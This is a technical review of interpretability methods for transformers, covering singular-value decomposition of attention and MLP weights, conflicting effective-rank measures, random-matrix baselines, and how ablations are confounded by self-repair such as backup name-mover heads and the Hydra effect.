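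Listing the phrases closest to a mode gave coherent labels but missed much of its content. For example, a mode for a red apple might match "red" or "apple", but neither word alone describes it. Gentile and colleagues therefore wrote each output direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. Their algorithm adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that capture what is still missing and resemble those already chosen. One mode was decomposed into "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and two similar phrases. Another combined "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos" and other phrases about pairs.

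A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated how well the phrases in each label fitted together. That rating cannot reveal a label that is coherent but wrong, so the other tests are more informative:

- **Reconstruction.** Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors in the last layer with the weighted sums of phrases. Classification accuracy hardly changed on several image datasets, although the sums did not match the original vectors perfectly.
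- **Matching images.** They searched a collection of 12 million images for those whose internal vectors were most similar to each mode. A model that can process images rated the agreement between these images and the labels, and the scores were consistently high.
- **Editing.** They removed modes whose labels referred to backgrounds and tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds in front of the wrong habitat.

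The editing test has the clearest control, because they also removed the same number of modes at random:

| Version of the model | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random modes removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, with labels from their activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Modes with background labels removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

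The labels helped identify which modes to remove. The test gives less evidence that each label is accurate, since swapping "beach" and "forest" between two background modes would not change the result.

Other edits had much smaller effects. Removing modes related to nudity and violence was meant to make the model retrieve safe images and captions even for unsafe queries. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The labels may have missed relevant modes, or the information may pass through parts of the network that the edit did not change. Gentile and colleagues note that a mode's contribution also depends on how well the inputs match its input direction, and on the attention scores.

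They also studied what fine-tuning adds by subtracting the original OV matrix from the fine-tuned one and decomposing the difference. When the model was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, the strongest modes of the difference had labels such as "alpine flowers", while the singular vectors of the full matrices had hardly changed.

### When the list and the function disagree

We cannot tell from a clear theme when a head uses it, or whether the head promotes or suppresses the words. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared token lists with the measured effects of heads in Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. They gave the model a false claim, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then had it complete the same sentence. They measured how much each head favoured the true or the false answer, and grouped the results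 by type of answer.

| Head | Theme of its token lists | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20.18 | Locations and languages | Favours the true answer when it is a location or language |
| 21.7 | Food, clothing and hobbies | Favours the true answer when it is an organisation |
| 24.5 | English-speaking Commonwealth countries | Favours the false answer for locations and the true one for languages |
| 15.17 | Little beyond grammar | Favours the false answer more than any other head |

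The list matches the function only for head 20.18. The list for head 21.7 is readable but apparently unrelated to the head's function, though Campregher and colleagues note that this head's effect is much weaker. For head 24.5, the list gives the right topic but doesn't show that the head works in opposite directions on two kinds of question. Head 15.17 has an important role, but its list has almost no theme. Its effect suggests that it copies whatever it attends to, in which case it would not need its own topic.

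Interpreting a direction by its token list also requires that the direction keep its meaning between the layer that writes it and the unembedding. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested this in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. They added output directions from its weights to the residual stream while the model ran, and compared the change in the logits with the scores from the unembedding matrix. For MLPs in the first six layers, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07, so the token lists barely predicted the effect on the output. In the last layer, it was about 0.91. For attention, the correlation was between 0.00 and 0.53 in the first six layers and 0.75 in the last.

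This test is small, with up to eight texts and one fixed intervention strength. But it gives some reason to distrust token lists from early layers even when they look sensible, and it may help explain why Millidge and Black found fewer readable modes in those layers.

### Right angles and overlapping features

SVD always returns orthogonal directions, but features in superposition need not be orthogonal. Suppose a head copies two features with unit directions f_1 and f_2 that are 60 degrees apart, so that W_OV = f_1 f_1^T + f_2 f_2^T. Neither SVD mode is one of these features. The stronger mode, with a singular value of 1.5, points along f_1 + f_2, and the weaker one, with a singular value of 0.5, points along f_1 − f_2. If the features are fire and smoke, the stronger mode's token list mixes words for both, and the weaker mode's list contrasts them.

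SVD also cannot return more directions than the rank of the matrix, however many features a head handles. Millidge and Black accepted that SVD would miss part of a dense set of features. They argued that a singular vector may still be a useful average of related features if the model places them close together. They said they were also working on sparse coding, which can find more directions than there are dimensions.

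Averaging may also explain why the top mode, which an analyst is likely to inspect first, is often the least readable. If many features share a component, their contributions along it add up, and the shared component dominates the top mode. Millidge and Black found that the top mode of a head usually just separated very common tokens from very rare ones. Davis Brown applied SVD to image classifiers and found the same pattern. In VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, the top mode tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes.

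Singular vectors are also not unique when their singular values are equal. For example, a head might copy three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each direction is a unit vector f, summing f f^T over the three gives 1.5 times the identity matrix on that plane. Both singular values are then 1.5, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular vectors. The matrix alone isn't enough to recover the number of features or their directions.

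Nearly equal singular values cause almost as much trouble as equal ones. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the coordinate axes. Changing the two zeros to 0.005 rotates these vectors by 22.5 degrees. The plane they span stays the same, so an analyst can still interpret the plane, but labels for the individual directions mean little. A head that copies almost everything equally well would have many directions with nearly equal singular values, which might be why the lists for head 15.17 look meaningless.

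Millidge and Black replied to this objection that the singular values in the attention heads they studied were reasonably well spaced. In the head they plotted, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and they saw no neighbouring values close enough to be a concern. This is only partly reassuring, because even a tenfold exponential decline over 64 modes leaves neighbouring values less than 4% apart. A simple check is to add a little noise to the matrix and see which directions stay nearly the same.

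### Do features line up with singular vectors?

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give the most detailed answer to the objection about right angles. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, they argue that training can move features and singular vectors towards each other. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. They then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token. These two features moved to right angles with all the others, and the strongest mode of W_QK lined up with them.

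The same happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions, when the head had to recognise 20 pairs. All 20 aligned with singular vectors, and the more important pairs had larger singular values. Franco and colleagues also prove that if the features are spread evenly in all directions and only one pair matters to the head, training aligns the top singular vectors exactly with that pair. If the features are not spread evenly but interfere only slightly with each other, the alignment is approximate.

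On this account, features can overlap as long as the head responds to only a few of them. Those few separate from the rest, because overlap would make them harder to reconstruct. The argument is weaker for a head that responds to more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model, some features then shared a mode, although most singular vectors still aligned with features.

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. Leaving out the division by 8, an attention score is a sum with one term for each mode:

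x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

If modes correspond to features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate the sum. Franco and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M, using sentences with two names like those Wang and colleagues studied. They compared the score of the attended token with the average score of the others. In heads known to matter for this task, one to four modes typically accounted for the difference. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so low rank alone does not explain it.

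This is good evidence that singular directions are natural units for these heads on this task. It doesn't show that each direction carries exactly one feature, and not every head showed strong concentration. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions shared by many features, as the top modes of OV matrices seem to do.

The largest terms often belonged to modes with some of the smallest singular values. A mode with a small σ_k can still contribute a lot if the residual stream has large components along u_k and v_k. Reading only the modes with the largest singular values in these heads would have missed much of what determined the attention. Some researchers therefore rank modes by their effect on data or learn masks over them, while others study singular directions as channels between heads. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) reports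 that individual directions can reveal clean sub-computations within a model's components.

Another response is to allow directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Manvi and Tajreen split the columns of a weight matrix into blocks and decompose each block separately, so output directions from different blocks can overlap. On 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, they measured the fraction of the squared length of a layer's output that lay along each direction, and subtracted the fraction for a random direction. In the five MLP layers for which they give figures, the average difference was between 0.012 and 0.016 for ordinary SVD. With blocks, it was between 0.107 and 0.172 in four of these layers and 0.013 in the other.

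The comparison is unfair to ordinary SVD, which scores very low on this measure. With the default settings, the blocks yield 36 directions, and the comparison uses the same number from ordinary SVD. The ordinary SVD directions are at right angles, so their shares of the output's squared length can't add up to more than 1, and 36 of them can't average more than 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks may nearly coincide, in which case the measure counts the same part of the output more than once. If the averages do cover 36 directions, the ordinary SVD directions together accounted for roughly 40–60% of the squared length, which is a respectable share. The figures for attention have another weakness, because they come from W_O alone instead of W_OV.

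### MLPs without the obstacle

All of these methods decompose one matrix at a time, which is a serious limitation in an MLP, where GELU comes between W_in and W_out. A single mode of W_in usually affects many neurons, and after GELU their activations are no longer a multiple of one fixed pattern.

A bilinear MLP avoids this by replacing GELU with multiplication. It computes two vectors, Ax and Bx, multiplies them entry by entry, and applies an output matrix. Let a_n and b_n be the nth rows of A and B, written as columns, and let c_n be how strongly neuron n writes along some chosen output direction. The amount that the MLP writes along that direction is then

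Σ_n c_n (a_n · x)(b_n · x) = x^T Q x, with Q = Σ_n c_n a_n b_n^T.

The value of x^T Q x depends only on the symmetric part of Q, which is the average of Q and its transpose. If this part has unit eigenvectors e_k with eigenvalues λ_k, then x^T Q x = Σ_k λ_k (e_k · x)². For a single neuron that multiplies x_1 by x_2, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2. The sum is then (x_1 + x_2)²/4 − (x_1 − x_2)²/4, which equals x_1 x_2. The weights therefore describe the nonlinear step exactly for every input x to the MLP.

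*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses bilinear layers to derive both the input features and their interactions directly from the weights. These features need not be sparse, so many may be active on the same input, which makes the result harder to read. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal, so overlapping features cause the same problem as in SVD. The method is exact only for models with bilinear layers, so it cannot be applied directly to GPT-2 or other models with GELU MLPs.

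## Effective rank and how to measure it

Effective rank is a loose name for numbers that summarise how many modes carry a matrix's strength. Researchers want one such number per matrix to compare heads, layers or stages of training, because a singular value decomposition of one attention head in GPT-2 small gives up to 64 nonzero singular values, and the model has 144 heads. The algebraic rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, does little to distinguish trained matrices because their singular values are rarely exactly zero. *SMoA* (2026) counts only the values above a small tolerance and still describes pretrained transformer weights as close to full rank. The common definitions of effective rank can differ severalfold on the same matrix.

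### One spectrum, seven answers

Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and seven of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | Number of nonzero σ_k | 8 |
| Variance-threshold rank, 90% | Fewest modes that hold 90% of Σσ_k² | 1 |
| Variance-threshold rank, 99% | Fewest modes that hold 99% of Σσ_k² | 7 |
| Stable rank | Σσ_k² / σ_1² | 1.07 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ_k²)² / Σσ_k⁴ | 1.14 |
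| Entropy rank, squared values | exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), with p_k = σ_k² / Σσ_j² | 1.45 |
| Entropy rank, plain values | exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σσ_j | 4.39 |

The two entropy ranks treat each mode's share of the total as a probability. With plain values, the strong mode has a share of 10/17 and each weak one has 1/17. The entropy is then 1.48, which gives a rank of e^1.48, or 4.39. Squaring the values first raises the strong mode's share to 100/107, which lowers the entropy to 0.37 and the rank to 1.45.

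In a tutorial on effective dimensionality, Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as finding the equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank, the participation ratio and both entropy ranks all equal k. Otherwise, these four measures always follow the order of the table, from the stable rank (lowest) to the plain entropy rank (highest). Threshold ranks have no fixed place in this order.

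No formula converts one measure into another, and two measures can order the same two matrices differently. A matrix with exactly two nonzero singular values, which are equal, has a stable rank of 2 and an entropy rank of 2. The matrix in the table has a lower stable rank (1.07) but a higher plain entropy rank (4.39).

Roy and Vetterli proposed the original version, which uses plain singular values, for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They did so because algebraic rank takes only whole-number values and is therefore hard to minimise numerically. They proved that the entropy rank lies between 1 and the algebraic rank, and that rescaling or rotating the matrix leaves it unchanged. They also noted that these properties still hold, with minor changes, when the singular values are normalised in other ways.

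Roy and Vetterli also interpreted the entropy rank using random vectors whose variances along a set of perpendicular directions are σ_1, σ_2 and so on. If one multiplies components of many such vectors together, the entropy rank is the average number of significant coefficients per vector needed to approximate the products. For a weight matrix, squared singular values arguably fit this interpretation better, because inputs spread evenly over all directions produce outputs with variances σ_k². But real inputs are not spread evenly, so neither version gives the number of directions that a layer uses on text.

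Current papers use the same name for different quantities:

- Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank* uses squared values for the QK and OV products. It credits the definition to "Roy & Bhatt", which is a mistake for Roy and Vetterli.
- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) defines effective rank as the entropy itself, without the exponential, which would give 1.48 for the example.
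- *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses a 99% threshold, and *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) uses several, including 90%.
- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses plain singular values for weights. For features it applies the same formula to a covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred feature matrix.

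An effective rank reported on its own therefore can't be compared across papers. Readers also need the formula, the matrix and the largest value that the matrix could have reached. In GPT-2 small, an effective rank of 50 is close to the limit of 64 for a single head but far below the limit of 768 for a whole MLP matrix.

### What moves the number besides function

A head already has a high effective rank at initialisation. If the entries of W_Q and W_K are independent random numbers, the participation ratio of W_QK in a GPT-2 small head is about 55 out of a possible 64. The scale of the initial weights also affects effective rank. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the normalised query and key matrices tend towards rank one when training starts from very small weights.

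Weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, also lowers rank. Suppose a mode of W_QK has strength σ = ab, where W_Q contributes the factor a and W_K contributes b. The usual squared penalty, (a² + b²)/2, is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals σ. Penalising the squares of the separate weights therefore amounts to penalising the sum of the product's singular values. This penalty increases at the same rate with the strength of every mode, so it can drive the weak ones to zero. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) develops this argument for attention, confirms the reduction in rank in trained networks, and finds that it can harm language models.

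Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured the effect in the more modern OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters. The usual weight decay of 0.1 left W_QK and W_OV near full rank. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of W_QK but left W_OV near full rank. Among the settings they tried at this length of training, 1.0 also gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so the rank of W_QK can fall by half without the model becoming less useful.

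Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, directly penalised the sum of the singular values of each weight matrix. In a LLaMA model with 257 million parameters, this reduced the mean entropy rank (plain values) by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by only 1.10%. When they applied the penalty to an already trained model with 124 million parameters, the loss was substantially higher at the same effective rank. The low-rank model had learned a different solution, and the ordinary one may depend on its weaker modes, so the 2.17-fold reduction does not mean that more than half of the rank in an ordinary model is idle.

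The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, has a similar effect. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, a common choice, with Muon, which spreads each update more evenly over the singular directions. Query matrices trained with Muon had flatter spectra, with stable ranks two to three times higher. After 30 billion tokens, models with the same architecture reached losses within about 0.002 of each other under the two optimisers. A threefold difference in stable rank therefore need not mean a difference in performance, although models with similar losses may still compute different things.

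Folding the layer norm's learned scale (its gains) into the next matrix changes the measured effective rank without changing what the model computes. Suppose the next matrix is the 2 × 2 identity and the gains are 10 and 1. The entropy rank, computed from unsquared singular values, is 2 for the matrix alone and 1.36 with the gains folded in. Ndubuaku and colleagues include the gains in the product of W_O and W_V when they write the action of an attention layer on a single token. This version of the product is more sensible to measure because it includes everything that rescales the layer's input except the input-dependent divisor.

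The last problem is analysing W_Q alone, because in models without rotary embeddings its singular values depend on an arbitrary choice of query and key coordinates. One choice makes all 64 singular values of W_Q equal, which gives an effective rank of 64 whatever the head does, and another makes W_Q almost rank one. Weight decay favours a balanced split between W_Q and W_K, but even then W_Q has a flatter spectrum than W_QK. If W_QK had the spectrum from the table, a balanced W_Q would have one singular value of √10 and seven of 1, giving it a stable rank of 1.7, compared with 1.07 for W_QK.

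Many studies stack the query matrices of all heads in a layer into one large matrix, which hides differences between heads. It is also easy to multiply W_Q and W_K in the wrong order. Mechanistic Validity's *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis* gives the QK product the dimensions of the head, 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small, instead of 768 × 768. The 64 × 64 product generally has different singular values from the QK circuit.

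### Rank during training

Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix in small transformers, with and without MLPs, for up to 105 billion tokens. The stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. In matrices that write to the residual stream, it kept rising until the learning rate began to fall. This happened in the MLP output matrices of standard models and in the attention output matrices of models without MLPs. They suggest that models learn where to attend early in training but keep accumulating content. The timing fits this account, but stable rank could also rise because noise spreads over many directions.

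*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities* (2026) reports the opposite trend, in which the stable ranks of weights and internal representations fall together, and links it to unstable training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracked W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O separately in a 12-layer model over 30,000 steps. It found that their 99% threshold rank stayed well above one and interprets this as a sign of healthy training. However, a threshold rank above one rules out little more than total collapse. By the same measure, the spectrum in the table has a rank of 7, even though one mode holds 93% of its squared strength.

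Rank also depends on architecture. NYU Tandon's *Random matrix analysis reveals capacity bottlenecks in transformer multi-head attention* summarises a comparison by Nandan Kumar Jha and Brandon Reagen. Standard attention lost rank after five layers, while one form of multi-head latent attention, a compressed design, kept more than 60% of its normalised rank in every layer.

### The random-matrix baseline

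The Marchenko–Pastur law supplies the random-matrix prediction for a single weight matrix. For a large m × n matrix with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation s, where m is at most n, the singular values fall between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m).

A 64 × 768 matrix with s = 0.02 should therefore have singular values between about 0.39 and 0.71. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a small singular value is never unusual.

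*Small Singular Values Matter* found strong departures from the law in the query matrices, but only small ones in the attention output matrices. In Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values began to line up with the activations within the first 1,000 updates, in every type of matrix. The directions with the smallest singular values lined up only late in training, mainly in the MLPs.

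The law does not apply directly to W_QK, because the entries of a product of two random matrices depend on one another. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida) makes this objection to earlier work that treated attention as a matrix with independent entries. A fair baseline for a head is the product of two random matrices with the same shapes as its W_Q and W_K, which takes seconds to simulate.

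Agreement with the baseline does not show that a matrix is unimportant. *Small Singular Values Matter* also trained an image classifier twice, once normally and once keeping the weights close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from three layers hardly affected the first network but sharply reduced the accuracy of the second. Another test froze the first two layers at their random values and trained only the rest. The later layers learned to rely on those random weights, so removing 80% of the total singular value from the frozen layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while a fully trained network stayed at about 50%.

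Trained spectra are often heavy-tailed, meaning the number of large values declines gradually, roughly as a power law, without a sharp edge. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney used the shape of spectra to follow learning in image models, and later work with colleagues linked large outliers to well-trained matrices. Heavy tails make the choice of rank measure matter even more because there is no natural cutoff. If 64 singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the stable rank is 1.6, the 90% threshold rank is 6, the 99% threshold rank is 31, and the plain entropy rank is 29.

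### Removing the weakest modes

*Small Singular Values Matter* also tested whether weak modes affect predictions. It divided the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured how much worse Pythia predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum. Removing weak modes barely changes the stable rank. In the spectrum from the table, removing one lowers it from 1.07 to 1.06.

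When the smallest tenth of singular values was removed from BERT before fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but removing the same group after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. BERT could learn the task without these modes, but came to depend on them if they were present during fine-tuning. The later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

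Andriianov and colleagues offer the best evidence for a practical link between effective rank and performance. In a model trained with their penalty, they could cut each matrix to its entropy-based effective rank without much loss of quality, but cutting further caused a steep decline. They prefer this measure to stable rank because one dominant singular value can keep the stable rank near one while many other modes still matter. But cutting the token embeddings and the output matrix to their effective rank did serious harm. The evidence also comes from models whose training had pushed weak modes towards zero, so the link may not hold for ordinary models.

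### Sorting heads by their QK spectra

*Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* (2025), a LessWrong post, proposes using the whole spectrum to classify attention heads without running the model. For each head, it takes the squared singular values of W_QK, divides them by their mean, and makes a 24-bin histogram. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the heads into six groups. This is meant to speed up the search for circuits. If one head doesn't matter for a task, researchers might put off testing other heads from the same group.

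In the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the average spectrum of each group closely follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves with a shape parameter α and a scale parameter. This is less informative than it sounds. Dividing by the mean fixes the scale once α is known, so only one free parameter remains, and it is closely related to a familiar rank. For a head with n nonzero singular values whose squares follow a gamma distribution,

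participation ratio = n α / (α + 1).

A group with α = 1 thus has a participation ratio of half the head dimension. To the extent that the gamma curve fits, the taxonomy mostly sorts heads by effective rank.

The post also finds trends across layers. In three versions of Mistral 7B, the spread of the spectrum declines almost steadily with depth. In Llama 3.1 405B, layers 33 to 48 have spectra with unusually thin tails. The post suggests that these layers either are undertrained or perform many functions, but the spectrum cannot distinguish between these explanations. The post leaves for future work a test of whether heads in the same group do similar things. The clustering algorithm would return six groups for any set of heads, because that number was chosen by hand. All the models use rotary embeddings, so the product W_QK without a rotation describes attention only at distance zero.

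### Inferences from rank

Algebraic rank is most safely used to rule things out. If W_OV has rank 3, the head cannot carry four independent directions to four independent outputs, whatever text the model receives. Likewise, no head in GPT-2 small can have an OV table equal to the identity on all 50,257 tokens, because the table's rank cannot exceed 64. A low-rank table can still copy in a weaker sense, where each token raises its own logit more than any other. For example, if the tokens are placed at equal intervals around a circle and each table entry is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, the table has rank 2 and every token still raises its own logit the most, but only by a tiny margin.

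Singular values also bound the error of a low-rank approximation. Keeping only the k strongest modes changes the output for any input by at most σ_(k+1) times the input's length. A low effective rank alone gives no comparable bound, since real inputs may lie mostly along the weak modes.

A head with a low effective rank can still be hard to describe. *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis* suggests that such a head performs a concentrated and potentially interpretable operation, but a rank-one QK circuit can read a direction that mixes thousands of unrelated tokens, and an analyst may find no short description of it. A head can also have the highest possible rank and be easy to describe, for example if it copies every vector in a 64-dimensional subspace unchanged.

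Low rank also does not make a head important. Mechanistic Validity warns that a low-rank head may be irrelevant and a high-rank head may be critical. It pairs effective rank with the local learning coefficient, which depends on the loss and therefore on data.

The same guide is less careful about high rank, and treats a value close to the head dimension as a sign that the head "uses full capacity". But effective rank measures only what the weights could do. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* examined five models and found flat QK spectra, although attention on actual text had a much lower effective rank. A randomly initialised GPT-2 head has a participation ratio of about 55 out of 64, so by the guide's standard it would be close to "full capacity" before any training.

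## Why weight measurements are unaffected when a model compensates for damage

To find out whether a model relies on a head, researchers usually perform an ablation, in which they remove the head's output while the model runs and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. A small drop in prediction quality suggests that the head is unimportant, but only if the rest of the model behaves as before. Often, later components contribute more in the same forward pass (a single run of the model on a text) and make up for part of the removal, which is called runtime compensation or self-repair.

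### Two heads and a misleading ablation

Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" is 4.0 higher than its logit for "John". Head A contributes 2.0 of this difference, a later head B contributes 0.5, and the other components contribute 1.5. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 2.2.

| | From A | From B | From the rest | Total | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | – |
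| A removed | 0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| B removed | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

B matters more than A if judged by the drop from removing each head separately, although A supplies four times as much in the intact model. These two drops add up to 0.8, but removing both heads together causes a drop of 2.5.

Head A's contribution of 2.0 is its direct effect, the part of the score that comes straight from the head's output to the residual stream. The drop of 0.3 is its total effect, which includes the response of later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For head A, this is −0.3 − (−2.0) = 1.7 logits. If the result is negative for a head that was helping, later components contributed less to the logit without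 it, which the paper calls breakage.

Researchers must also choose what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head is writing but keeps the information that it is writing a name.

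### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues first observed self-repair in the sentences about Mary and John, where GPT-2 small favours the correct name by 3.56 logits on average. When they knocked out the Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), other heads that normally contribute little, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began to copy the correct name to the output. They also found two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

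Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names on more general text, even when the model is undamaged. When the researchers gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, skipping the layers in between, the backups started moving names. Both groups of heads therefore seem to respond to the same signal, and the name movers may usually remove it before the backups can read it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this circuit notes that whether the backups belong to it depends on how one defines a minimal circuit.

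### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct effect on the model's original top token with that layer's direct effect in the intact run.

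In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top token, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this token was missing.

Ablating a component can leave a score unchanged for two different reasons. Suppose the component adds x to the score. If a later component always cancels that contribution, it never reached the output, so removing it changes nothing. If the later component instead adds x only when the earlier one is missing, the model was using the earlier component and now has a substitute.

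In Chinchilla's middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all of the response there came from MLPs subtracting less from the score, so the metaphor of a hydra growing new heads fits the earlier layers better.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B also compensates for damage but was trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it, though dropout may have contributed in GPT-2.

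### Normalisation and neurons that erase

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model, looking at the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

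Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all the remaining contributions. If no other component responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

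where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

Pythia-160M allows a clean test because no attention or MLP layer takes input from the heads in its last layer. For head 11.2, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

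They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The figure is rough because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% before averaging. Elsewhere they give 30% as an upper estimate of a different quantity, normalisation's share of self-repair.

Neurons in later MLPs account for another part of the compensation. If a head adds x to the correct token's logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons are often responsible for much of it. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on over 40% of the selected tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of what head 30.8 had contributed. The neurons involved vary between prompts. When one Pythia-160M head was ablated, no neuron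 ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

These findings don't divide self-repair neatly into two parts, because many other neurons also shift slightly, in both directions, and attention heads can respond too. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely.

They also offer some reassurance for circuit research, because components differ so widely in importance that a partial repair rarely changes which ones stand out. This is less true of borderline components, or on narrow tasks where repair may be complete.

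### An opposition already in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a common explanation. They think the components that seem to repair the damage were already counteracting the removed component, and the ablation merely removes that opposition.

To test this on GPT-2 small, they gradually changed the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9. Each sentence had a partner with the two names exchanged. At a dose λ of +1, both heads keep their normal outputs. At −1 they have their outputs from the partner sentence, and at 0 they are halfway between and favour neither name. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much every later head supported the correct name, and fitted the line

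contribution = own + γλ.

A backup that switches on only when the name movers fail should give a curve that stays flat and then rises. A head that always opposes the name movers should give a straight line with a negative slope γ, because it has less to oppose as λ falls.

Ten heads of the published circuit lie in layers 10 and 11, where they can read what 9.6 and 9.9 write. Seven of them closely followed a straight line with a clearly nonzero slope, and all seven slopes were negative:

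| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
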